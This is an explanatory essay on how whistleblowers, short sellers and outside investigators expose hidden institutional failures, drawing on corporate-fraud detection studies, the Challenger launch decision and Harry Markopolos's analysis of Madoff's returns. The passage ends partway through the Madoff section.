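# Whistleblowers, short sellers and outside investigators as detectors of institutional failure

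## Who finds hidden failures first

Companies, public agencies and other institutions sometimes fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. A firm may invent profits, a manager may ignore a warning about a faulty part, or a computer system may produce wrong records that everyone trusts. Most countries have official detectors whose job is to find such failures. Regulators inspect, auditors check accounts, and boards of directors supervise managers. In many well-known cases, however, someone without that job knew about the failure before they did.

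Such people fall into three broad kinds. A whistleblower is a present or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. An outside investigator is a journalist, analyst, academic or private person who looks into an institution without a duty to do so. A short seller bets that a company's share price will fall, by selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. For example, a trader who borrows a share, sells it for $100 and buys it back at $60 returns the share and keeps $40, less the cost of borrowing. If the price rises to $150 instead, the trader loses $50. An activist short seller also publishes the case against the company. Even the positions of short sellers who publish nothing are counted in the short interest, the number of a company's shares sold short and not yet bought back.

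Unlike these people, a regulator can demand documents and impose fines, and an auditor can refuse to sign the accounts. But a regulator has to divide its attention among thousands of institutions, most of them honest, while a bookkeeper sees the same ledger every day.

### Four steps to exposure

Before a hidden failure is corrected, someone has to see it, say so and be believed, and the institution or an authority above it has to act.

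Exposing a hidden failure means seeing it, speaking up, being believed and getting someone to act, and each step has its own obstacles. Seeing it takes access or patience. Speaking up often means sending a tip, a report of suspected wrongdoing to an authority, and it can bring retaliation (punishment for reporting), such as dismissal, a lawsuit or exclusion from a trade. Some laws offer an award to offset that risk, paid out of the penalties that a tip leads to. Belief depends partly on the base rate, the share of all warnings that are true. Officials who know that most of their tips are worthless will be slow to trust the next one. Even when everyone accepts the facts, people may not act because acting is expensive or embarrassing.

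A hidden failure is exposed and corrected only if every step in the process succeeds, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding once the one before it has. The chance of exposure and correction is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. If the chance at one step drops to 10 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 7 per cent, and perfecting the other three steps would raise it only to 10 per cent.

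Extra witnesses make it more likely that someone reports a fraud, but they may not make a regulator more likely to act. If five employees know of a fraud and each independently has a one in ten chance of speaking, the chance that at least one speaks is 41 per cent. The real chance is probably lower, because employees who share a boss may not decide independently. If a regulator ignores this kind of complaint nine times in ten, whoever makes it, five complaints are little more likely than one to prompt action.

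### Frauds at large American companies

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010, is the best-known attempt to count who finds corporate fraud first. It starts from class actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of a group of shareholders. American law firms file one after almost any sharp fall in a share price, so a serious fraud at a large company rarely comes out without one. Many of these suits, however, have little merit.

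Dyck and colleagues started with 2,171 suits from 1996 to 2004 and kept the 501 against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then dropped suits that judges dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million (roughly the sum that earlier research treats as the line between nuisance suits and substantive ones) and some special types, such as disputes over how banks allotted shares in new listings. From the 230 left, they removed 14 in which the company could not have known the bad news when it made its optimistic statement. The remaining 216 include Enron and WorldCom. These suits settle before a verdict, almost always without an admission, so the cases are, strictly speaking, only alleged frauds, and some may be gross negligence or plain error.

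For each case they read about 800 news articles to find who set the disclosure in motion. This is often not the person whom the press later called the whistleblower. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the insider associated with the scandal. A law student and at least one of the professors coded every case separately, and a year later the professors recoded them all without consulting the first results. As a check they looked at share prices, which fell by about 20 per cent on average in the two days around the date they had chosen.

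Short sellers who expose a fraud have good reasons to hide, and one openly came first in only 5 cases. Dyck and colleagues therefore examined short interest before each exposure. They reassigned a case to short sellers if average short interest over the last three months was more than three standard deviations above the previous year's level. This moved 17 cases and brought the total to 22. The rule is generous, because a surge in short interest shows that some traders expected bad news, but they may have heard it from an insider or noticed the same trouble as everyone else. In 10 of the 17 cases, the company itself had made the announcement.

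In 64 of the 216 cases, management or the board broke the news, mostly after a change of managers or in a financial crisis. Dyck and colleagues set these aside because frauds that boards stop early never make the news, so a count of public scandals understates how much boards catch. That leaves 152 cases that someone else exposed. The last column of the table weights each case by the fines and settlements it led to, with a cap on the very largest.

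| First detector | Cases | Share of 152 | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
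| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Employees, short sellers, analysts and journalists came first in 89 of the 152 cases not classed as internal, or 59 per cent. Auditors, industry regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, came first in 46, or 30 per cent. That 30 per cent slightly overstates official detection, since an industry regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration does not look for false accounts and tends to find them while checking something else. Whether officials do badly or only moderately depends a good deal on how one treats the 64 internal cases, because crediting boards with all of them raises official detections to 110 out of 216, about half.

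Dyck, Morse and Zingales's earlier working paper (2007) gave employees a 19 per cent share, industry regulators 16, auditors and the media 14 each, and the SEC 6. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the sample as 230 cases. The later version also had 230 cases before its last filter, so that filter probably accounts for its smaller sample. Auditors' share fell most in the revision, from 14 to 10.5 per cent, while the SEC's rose slightly. Employees lead in both versions, and the journal's figures are preferable.

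Employees lead in detecting fraud, even though a short seller stands to make far more from it. Dyck and colleagues attribute this to how easily employees find out. An employee learns of a fraud through ordinary work, often with no extra effort, whereas a short seller or an SEC lawyer has to search for it among many honest companies. In their statistical comparison, kinds of detector without inside access were about 15 percentage points less likely to detect a fraud first. That gap fades once they weight cases by size. In the largest frauds, enough is at stake for outsiders to investigate, and the media's share of detections rises to almost a quarter. A reporter gains little from exposing an obscure company, so the detection of smaller frauds depends more on insiders. Employees also come forward more often in healthcare, where the law allows them to be paid for it.

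The 17 per cent figure for employees is more likely too low than too high, because Dyck and colleagues could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off a journalist or analyst who got the credit.

Official detectors can also improve. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules for auditors and boards after Enron and WorldCom. Auditors exposed 6 per cent of the externally detected frauds before the act and 24 per cent afterwards, while the SEC's share rose from 5 to about 10 per cent. The share exposed by employees fell from 18 to 13 per cent, although the act was meant to protect them. But the later period contains only 38 cases, 9 of them exposed by auditors, and we cannot tell a lasting change from the alarm that followed the two scandals.

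### The frauds that nobody finds

All 216 frauds were eventually discovered. To estimate how many frauds never are, the same three professors needed a group of companies in which almost all fraud came to light. The collapse of an audit firm provided one.

Arthur Andersen audited Enron and roughly one in five large listed American companies. After the Enron scandal destroyed Andersen, its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the inherited books carefully. Journalists and short sellers also searched these companies for similar frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares frauds exposed at Andersen's former clients with frauds exposed at other companies over the same period.

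The reasoning is simple with made-up figures. Say that frauds come to light at 9 in every 100 former Andersen clients and at 3 in every 100 other companies. If the two groups cheated equally often, and if the extra scrutiny found everything, then 9 in 100 is the true rate of cheating and ordinary scrutiny finds a third of it. More generally:

chance of detection in normal times = rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at former Andersen clients

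Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Arthur Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets, looking at frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and surfaced between then and the end of 2003. The estimated chance of detection was 0.29 for securities frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for corrections of past accounts that went beyond clerical errors, 0.47 for shareholder suits over securities fraud and 0.52 for SEC enforcement releases. The researchers put most trust in the first two measures, which cover the sort of misconduct that a new auditor is likely to catch. Pooling those two gives a 0.33 chance of detection, or about one fraud in three, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45.

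In an average year, 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that figure by 0.33, the chance that a fraud comes to light, gives an estimate of about 10 per cent of large companies committing securities fraud each year, with a range of 7 to 14 per cent.

The second assumption, that scrutiny of the former clients found every fraud, is surely false. Any fraud it missed would make the true detection rate lower than a third, so Dyck and colleagues call their figure for undetected fraud a lower bound. The first assumption, that Andersen's clients were no worse than other companies, matters more, because if it were false, the estimate would exaggerate the amount of hidden fraud. Dyck and colleagues checked eight indicators for 1998 to 2000 and found no significant sign that the clients were worse. Corrections of past accounts were slightly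 more common among the clients, at 16.4 per cent of companies against 13.7, but the gap may be due to chance. If it is real, the detection rate on that measure would rise only from 0.34 to about 0.40. In 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had passed, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

A harder objection to answer is that nervous new auditors may also have corrected borderline entries that a calmer auditor would have let stand. If so, part of the "hidden fraud" is a stricter reading of the same books. This matters most for the corrections, which account for 168 of the cases, compared with 21 for the auditor-exposed frauds.

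In a draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) estimated that one quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven large companies was engaged in fraud. Their published figures imply less fraud and are at the low end of the other research they cite. That research includes a survey of 169 finance chiefs, from which its researchers concluded that 18 per cent of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance.

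In the one-third estimate, a fraud counts as caught only if it ended in a corrected account, a settlement or an enforcement action, so all four steps must have succeeded in some form. If the steps were equally reliable, each would have to work about three times in four for the multiplication above to give one third. The estimate doesn't show which step fails most often.

### What fraud examiners report

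Smaller frauds inside organisations of every size follow a different pattern. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, surveys its members every two years. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 completed cases from 143 countries and territories that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The typical case cost $104,000 and had run for a year.

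Tips were the first sign in 43 per cent of these cases, followed by internal audit with 15 per cent and review by managers with 13. Automated monitoring of transactions found 3 per cent, and external auditors 2. Employees sent 55 per cent of the tips, customers 21 and vendors 11, so employee tips were behind roughly a quarter of all the cases. Automated monitoring caught frauds sooner than tips did, typically after 7 months rather than 12, while frauds that the organisation learned of from the police had typically run for 24. Organisations with a hotline or similar channel discovered their frauds after a median of 11 months, and those without one after 17, though organisations that set up hotlines probably take more care in other ways too.

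The 43 per cent is not comparable with the 17 per cent for employees in the American lawsuits, because ACFE counts frauds against the employer. Nine cases in ten involved someone stealing or misusing the organisation's assets, and only 6 per cent involved false financial statements. An employee who reports a colleague for theft is usually helping the boss. In the lawsuits the suspects were often the bosses, so employees had far more to lose by reporting them.

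The sample is itself skewed. ACFE asked each member for the largest case he or she had investigated, and accepted it only if the investigation was complete and the member was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. The survey therefore leaves out tips that supervisors discarded. Members also chose whether to respond, and 59 per cent of respondents work as in-house examiners, whose organisations had already decided to pay someone to look for fraud. The survey is good evidence that tips start more successful investigations than any other source, but it doesn't measure how many tips succeed.

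### Failures outside the counts

Neither set of cases includes warnings that turned out to be wrong. Employees exposed 26 large frauds, but judging how much attention the next accusation deserves also requires knowing how many other employees accused honest companies in the same years.

Failures that are not frauds are also mostly missing from the counts. An unsafe machine may harm people without anyone falsifying an account, and managers may sincerely believe the output of a faulty computer system. The American sample includes such failures only when investors happen to sue over them. It includes Northeast Utilities, a power company, because its shareholders sued. Dyck and colleagues name an engineer, George Galatis, as the first detector in that case; he had come across his managers' conduct while trying to maintain safety standards.

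Government agencies have no shareholders to sue them, so the evidence on their failures comes from single cases. In these, a later inquiry collected the memos and took testimony on who knew, whom they told and how those people responded.

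## The Challenger engineers: insiders who saw the danger and were overruled

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch in the cold. Their managers reversed that advice before midnight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, investigated the accident.

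### The joint and its seals

Each shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters. Workers at the launch site stacked each booster from four steel segments, leaving three "field joints" per booster and six per flight. At each joint, the rim of one segment slotted into a groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap around the booster, and putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel.

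At ignition, rising gas pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it, with a secondary ring as backup. But the same pressure bent the steel and widened the gap at the primary ring by up to 0.029 inches within about 0.6 seconds. The ring had to seat before the gap grew too wide. If hot gas got past it first, a leak engineers call blow-by, the gas ate away the rubber while the ring was still moving into place.

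Cold rubber springs back slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal engineers, compared using a cold O-ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In early 1985 Thiokol squeezed an O-ring between metal plates, then drew the plates apart about as fast as the joint opened. At 100 degrees Fahrenheit the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Shuttles had flown safely at 75 degrees, so the rings evidently relied more on gas pressure than on their spring.

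After the accident, investigators tested O-rings with a starting gap of 0.004 inches, the average gap in the joint that failed. The Commission reported that the rings did not seal at 25 degrees Fahrenheit and sealed reliably without blow-by only at 55. It estimated that the coldest point of the failed joint was 28 degrees at launch, plus or minus 5. Its list of flights gives the joint temperature as 31 degrees, the figure statisticians have generally used.

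### Eight years of warnings

The first objections came from inside NASA. A pressure test in 1977 showed that the joint opened under load, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He also drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The Commission found no reply to either memo. Thiokol doubted the measurements and kept the design.

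In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning a single failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA then waived its rule requiring a backup, and many managers kept treating the secondary ring as a backup.

Gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. When more damage appeared in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. NASA accepted further erosion on that basis, with a margin of about 5 per cent. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches.

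A launch in January 1985, with the joints at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, was the coldest up to then. Soot blackened the grease behind the primary O-ring in two joints, over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. Thiokol told Marshall for the first time that cold made blow-by, the leak of hot gas past the ring, more likely, but judged the condition "not desirable but acceptable". Thiokol made its argument to Marshall's review in an 18-page briefing, which Marshall had cut to a single chart that did not mention temperature by the final review at NASA headquarters.

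That April a primary ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. It had never sealed, and gas had begun to erode the secondary ring as well. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolved or explained the problem. He then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's.

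On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, that the nozzle damage had made it untenable to keep flying without fear of failure while the company studied the joint. If the same thing happened in a field joint, he warned, the secondary ring might not seal it, and the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a team to work only on the joint. Lund announced a task force in August, but by October Boisjoly was complaining that managers gave it no support. His colleague Robert Ebeling opened a progress report with the word "HELP!" Ebeling also told other members of the task force that Thiokol should stop shipping motors. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

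The people who later opposed the launch had also helped to keep the shuttle flying. In August 1985 Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of seal damage and concluded that flights could safely continue. In December Allan McDonald, who directed the motor project at Thiokol, asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the company had not found a fix. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, told the Commission he wrote it because NASA had asked. Marshall staff then marked the problem closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake, so it did not come up as an open constraint at Challenger's readiness review.

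### The eve of the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January Ebeling heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18 degrees overnight, and called the seal engineers together. He then phoned McDonald, who was at the Kennedy Space Center for the launch. McDonald got a forecast of 26 degrees for the planned launch time, arranged a conference call with NASA, and insisted that engineers rather than programme managers make the recommendation.

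In the first call, at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, took this as a recommendation to postpone and wanted to alert the shuttle programme's senior managers. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed an answer, and he decided not to report them to those managers.

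The main call began at 8:45 and linked Utah, where Thiokol's engineers worked, with Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly explained that cold would slow the rings, and described the soot from the 53-degree flight. Someone asked him to quantify the risk. He could not, and said only that the cold was "away from goodness". Another participant pointed out that a flight at 75 degrees had also had blow-by. Boisjoly, who had inspected the parts from both flights, answered that the blow-by on the cold one was much worse. Lund then gave the engineers' recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53 degrees.

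Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programmes, for his view, and Kilminster backed the engineers. Mulloy replied that NASA had already accepted in 1982 that it might be relying on a single ring, and that nothing in the data changed that reasoning. Two tests had shown a ring sealing at 30 degrees. He also objected to setting a temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. McDonald remembered him asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy accepted that he had said something like this, but doubted that anyone outside the room in Florida had heard it. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

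Mulloy's objections had some merit. The 53-degree limit was the coldest the seals had been on any previous flight, not a temperature at which they had been shown to fail, and Thiokol had fired a motor on the ground at 40 degrees without damage. But the ground motors lay on their sides, and staff had smoothed the putty by hand before firing, which nobody could do in a stacked booster.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and Thiokol's private discussion lasted about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. He, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth vice-president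 then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as one had lost on the cold flight and still seal, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching and that nobody had polled the engineers.

Meanwhile, in Florida, McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz. He understood why they disputed the 53-degree limit, but not how they could accept a launch below 40 degrees, the lowest temperature for which anyone claimed to have qualified the motor. He told them that if the launch went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

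At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. In the fax that Kilminster signed, Thiokol acknowledged that the rings would be about 20 degrees colder than any before, that they would be harder and take longer to seat, and that more gas might get past them. It called the temperature data inconclusive.

Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, that night about rough seas in the area where ships would recover the boosters, but they did not mention the seals. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the engineers had resolved it. Lucas did not pass this on. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* (1986) reports that he told the Commission the reporting chain did not require him to, and that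 Rogers replied that he had had ample opportunity. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the NASA official above him in the launch decision, knew of the objection. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would have stopped the launch had he known. Officials had an obvious interest in saying so after the accident, but the Commission also thought a launch highly unlikely if those who decided had known all the facts.

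### What the flight record showed

In the discussion that night, people compared only the flights with damaged seals and found damage at both 53 and 75 degrees. This was a mistake, because the flights without damage also help show whether temperature mattered. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger. Seven of those flights had damage in a field joint, and the other 16 had all launched with their joints at 66 degrees or warmer.

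The obvious rival to temperature is the leak check. Before each flight, technicians blew air between the two rings to test them, and from early 1984 they used a higher pressure, 200 pounds per square inch. The air could punch holes in the putty that later focused hot gas on the ring. All the cold flights came after the change, so cold might have taken the blame for damage that the leak check caused. Sorting the Commission's list of flights by both factors gives this:

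| Leak-check pressure | Flights at 63°F or colder | Of these, damaged | Flights at 66°F or warmer | Of these, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or 100 psi | 0 | – | 8 | 1 |
| 200 psi | 4 | 4 | 11 | 2 |

Among flights with the high-pressure leak check, all 4 cold ones had damage, as did 2 of the 11 warm ones. If the six damaged flights had fallen at random among the fifteen, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest is about 1 in 90. Although this calculation uses few flights and a cutoff between cold and warm that was chosen after seeing the results, it is hard to blame the damage on the leak check alone.

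Joint damage did not always lead to disaster, so the engineers needed to know how likely the joint was to fail completely. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published an estimate using only data from the 23 flights before the accident. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31 degrees, and that waiting until the temperature reached 60 degrees would have reduced it to about 2 per cent.

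The estimate for 31 degrees is much less reliable than the other. No shuttle had flown below 53 degrees, so the estimate depends on extending a fitted curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight, and on further estimates of what happens once a ring is damaged. When the three statisticians allowed for their uncertainty, they got a range of possible risks with a mean of at least 16 per cent and a median of at least 13. A teaching example from BYU-Idaho gives a 99.96 per cent chance of "failure" at 31 degrees, but "failure" there means damage to at least one ring. The same formula gives about 75 per cent at 60 degrees, where most damaged joints would still have held.

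Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had made such a calculation. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces this partly to NASA's resistance to estimating risks as probabilities, and quotes Will Willoughby, its former head of reliability, as saying that statistics "don't count for anything". But the decision did not need a precise figure. By the statisticians' estimates, waiting would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points, so it was worthwhile if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as a delay.

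### Pressure, habit or bad charts

Pressure to launch probably made the managers readier to accept a reassuring argument. Many people have concluded that they knowingly gambled, but the testimony does not show that they thought they were taking a serious risk. The Commission found that Thiokol's management reversed itself, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol had reason to worry about its contract, and Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the work to a competitor. He told the Commission he believed his managers were under a lot of pressure. But Mason testified that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him, and NASA had canceled a launch attempt because of high winds only hours before the call. Hardy's promise not to overrule the contractor also fits badly with a plan to launch regardless of the risk.

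The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers find something that departs from the design, analyse it, and judge it acceptable. When the next flight returns safely, they come to expect the departure and judge the next one against it. People follow procedure at each step, so nobody has to break a rule or hide anything. The history of the joint fits this explanation well. The designers expected no erosion, but by 1984 the accepted limit was 0.090 inches, and by 1985 reviewers were passing recurrent damage because it was within earlier experience. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, had already compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next pull of the trigger seem safer.

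Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than the final night. By that night, the engineers who knew the seals best had stopped regarding the damage as normal. Boisjoly had rejected the accepted position in writing six months earlier, and Ray's objections dated from 1977. Managers had also repeatedly chosen what to leave out of reports to their superiors. After its own inquiry, the House Committee on Science and Technology (1986) put more blame on several years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol than on the communication failures the Commission had stressed.

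Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of data, put much of the responsibility on the engineers. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that they reached the right conclusion but presented it badly. None of their charts plotted damage against temperature for every flight, and one listed temperatures for only two flights. His own chart includes every flight, with the forecast launch temperature far to the left, and makes the danger look obvious.

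Wade Robison, Boisjoly and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tufte had misunderstood the engineers' argument. That night the engineers did not have the temperatures for all the flights, and Tufte had mixed ring temperatures with air temperatures. He had also combined different kinds of damage into one score, when the engineers feared blow-by. This reply seems right about the chart. In field joints, blow-by had occurred on just two flights, at 53 and 75 degrees, so a full plot of blow-by alone would have looked ambiguous too. The severity of the soot on the colder flight, together with the physics of cold rubber, persuaded Boisjoly.

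But the reply does not excuse the previous year's delay. Thiokol had named cold as a factor in February 1985, and either organisation could have compiled the temperature data before January 1986, but the Commission found that neither did. Boisjoly and Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how the rings behaved in the cold, but still had none to show when NASA asked.

### Having to prove the danger

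In a normal readiness review, the contractor certifies in writing that its equipment is ready, and NASA questions the evidence. The shuttle stays on the ground unless the contractor can show that the equipment is safe. During the call, these roles switched. Lund testified that he had always had to defend Thiokol's readiness to fly, and realised only days later that he had spent that evening trying to prove the motor would not work. He said, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

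He could not have proved it even with excellent data. At a 13 per cent risk of catastrophe, the joints would probably have held, and one safe launch in the cold would have seemed to refute the engineers. Feynman made a similar point to Boisjoly at the hearing, noting that several joints on the fatal flight did not fail. A rule that lets a launch go ahead unless someone proves it will fail would have allowed a launch with about a one in eight chance of killing everyone on board.

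The engineers also had no data below 53 degrees, which under the usual rule was a reason to wait. Once they had to prove the danger, the missing data weakened their case, and Kilminster could recommend launching because the evidence was inconclusive.

If a launch requires proof of safety, almost any objection could stop it, because no shuttle will ever be entirely safe. Mulloy was also right that a permanent 53-degree limit might have halted winter launches. But Thiokol had first suggested a delay of a few hours that evening, and NASA could have decided whether to wait for a warmer part of the day without settling the permanent rule.

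### After the accident

McDonald told the Commission about the conference call, according to the Online Ethics Center, and he and Boisjoly then testified against their employer's decision. Thiokol moved McDonald out of his job, but after members of Congress threatened its NASA contracts, the company put him in charge of redesigning the joint. Boosters with the new joint began flying in 1988. At a House hearing in 1986, Thiokol's leaders said they were proud of the employees who had testified, and named both men.

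Boisjoly fared worse. He was cut off from the redesign work and shunned by colleagues and neighbours. Within months he went on leave with post-traumatic stress, and he never returned to the company. He sued Thiokol without success, and later worked as a consulting engineer and lectured on ethics until his death in 2012. He wrote in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that neither organisation had adequately reconsidered its approach to risk.

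On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia and struck its left wing. NASA engineers asked for photographs of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, for which Vaughan worked as an adviser, found close parallels with Challenger. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, although the design rules did not allow it, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe, this time without the photographs that might have proved it.

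Boeing's Starliner capsule is a more mixed case. On its first flight with a crew, in June 2024, several thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station. Some had also failed on an uncrewed test in 2022, and NASA had flown again without finding the root cause. That August, NASA's managers could not agree that the capsule was safe enough to bring its two astronauts home. They sent it back empty, and the astronauts returned the following March in a SpaceX capsule. Bill Nelson, then NASA's head, cited the two lost shuttles in explaining the decision. Starliner landed safely, but this did not show that the caution was a mistake, just as the shuttle's 24 safe flights had not shown that the seals were sound. In February 2026 NASA published an inquiry that criticised leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware. Jared Isaacman, by then NASA's head, said the agency had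 let its wish for two companies that could fly astronauts influence its engineering decisions.

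## Harry Markopolos and Madoff: proving a fraud from outside

Unlike the Thiokol engineers, who knew the booster joint from working on it, Harry Markopolos never worked for the man he accused, Bernard Madoff. Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, ran one of Wall Street's largest share-dealing firms and, much less visibly, managed billions of dollars for investors. Markopolos was a portfolio manager at Rampart Investment Management in Boston. In 2000 he told the SEC that Madoff's investment returns could not be genuine, a conclusion he drew from marketing documents, reported returns and market data. He sent the SEC fuller versions of the case in 2001 and 2005.

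Markopolos was right that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, in which investors who withdraw are paid with other investors' money. Madoff sent his customers statements of trades he had never made. He pleaded guilty in March 2009 and received a 150-year sentence (Insurance Journal, 2009). He died in federal prison in April 2021.

Markopolos came to the case as a competitor. His *Timeline of Harry Markopolos' Investigation of Madoff Investment Scheme* dates its start to November 1999, when his colleague Frank Casey came across Madoff's fund and their firm, Rampart, told Markopolos to work out how the fund operated. By February 2000, after four hours of research, he was satisfied that it was fraudulent. His team needed several hundred more hours to work out what kind of fraud it was, according to *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress*, a news report on his 2009 testimony.

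### The strategy Madoff described

Much of the money reached Madoff through feeder funds, which raised it from investors and passed it to him to manage. One of them, Fairfield Sentry, told its investors that he used a "split-strike conversion". He would buy shares in 40 to 50 large American companies that together moved with the S&P 100, an index of 100 big companies, then buy put options on the index and sell call options on it.

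A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike price, on a set date, and a call option gives its owner the right to buy on the same terms. Index options pay out in cash, so a put pays the amount by which the index ends below the strike, and a call pays the amount by which it ends above. The seller of an option keeps the price the buyer paid and owes any payout.

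Suppose the index stands at 1,000 and an investor holds $1,000 of shares that follow it exactly. The investor pays $5 for a one-month put with a strike of 950 and sells a one-month call with a strike of 1,050 for $3, so the options cost $2 on balance. The prices are invented, but a put usually does cost more than a call equally far from the current level. Leaving out dividends, the month could end like this:

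| Index at month's end | Shares are worth | Put pays investor | Investor owes on call | Left after the $2 cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | $900 | $50 | – | $948 | −5.2% |
| 970 | $970 | – | – | $968 | −3.2% |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | – | – | $998 | −0.2% |
| 1,030 | $1,030 | – | – | $1,028 | +2.8% |
| 1,100 | $1,100 | – | $50 | $1,048 | +4.8% |

The options cut off large losses and large gains. In between, the investor gets whatever the index does, less a small cost, and loses money whenever the index falls. Moving the two strikes closer together makes returns steadier but limits the possible gains further. Bernard and Boyle (2009), in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, show that if both options have the same strike, the investor earns the interest rate on a safe loan. The options therefore cannot make the strategy's returns both steady and high.

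### What the numbers could prove

In his 2005 submission, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, Markopolos reported that Fairfield Sentry hardly moved with the index. Its beta was 0.06, so a 1 per cent rise in the index went with a rise of about 0.06 per cent in the fund. Its correlation with the index, which would be 1 if the two moved in step, was 0.3. Bernard and Boyle later calculated that, with plausible values for the market and strikes equally far above and below the current level, the strategy's correlation with the index stayed above 0.732 however close together the strikes were.

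They concluded that Madoff's returns were theoretically impossible, which goes slightly too far. Their formula assumes a manager who is always invested, but Madoff said he sometimes held cash. A manager who was often in cash and held shares only on good days could break the limit. The low correlation therefore proved that the options had not produced the returns, but it did not rule out extraordinarily good market timing.

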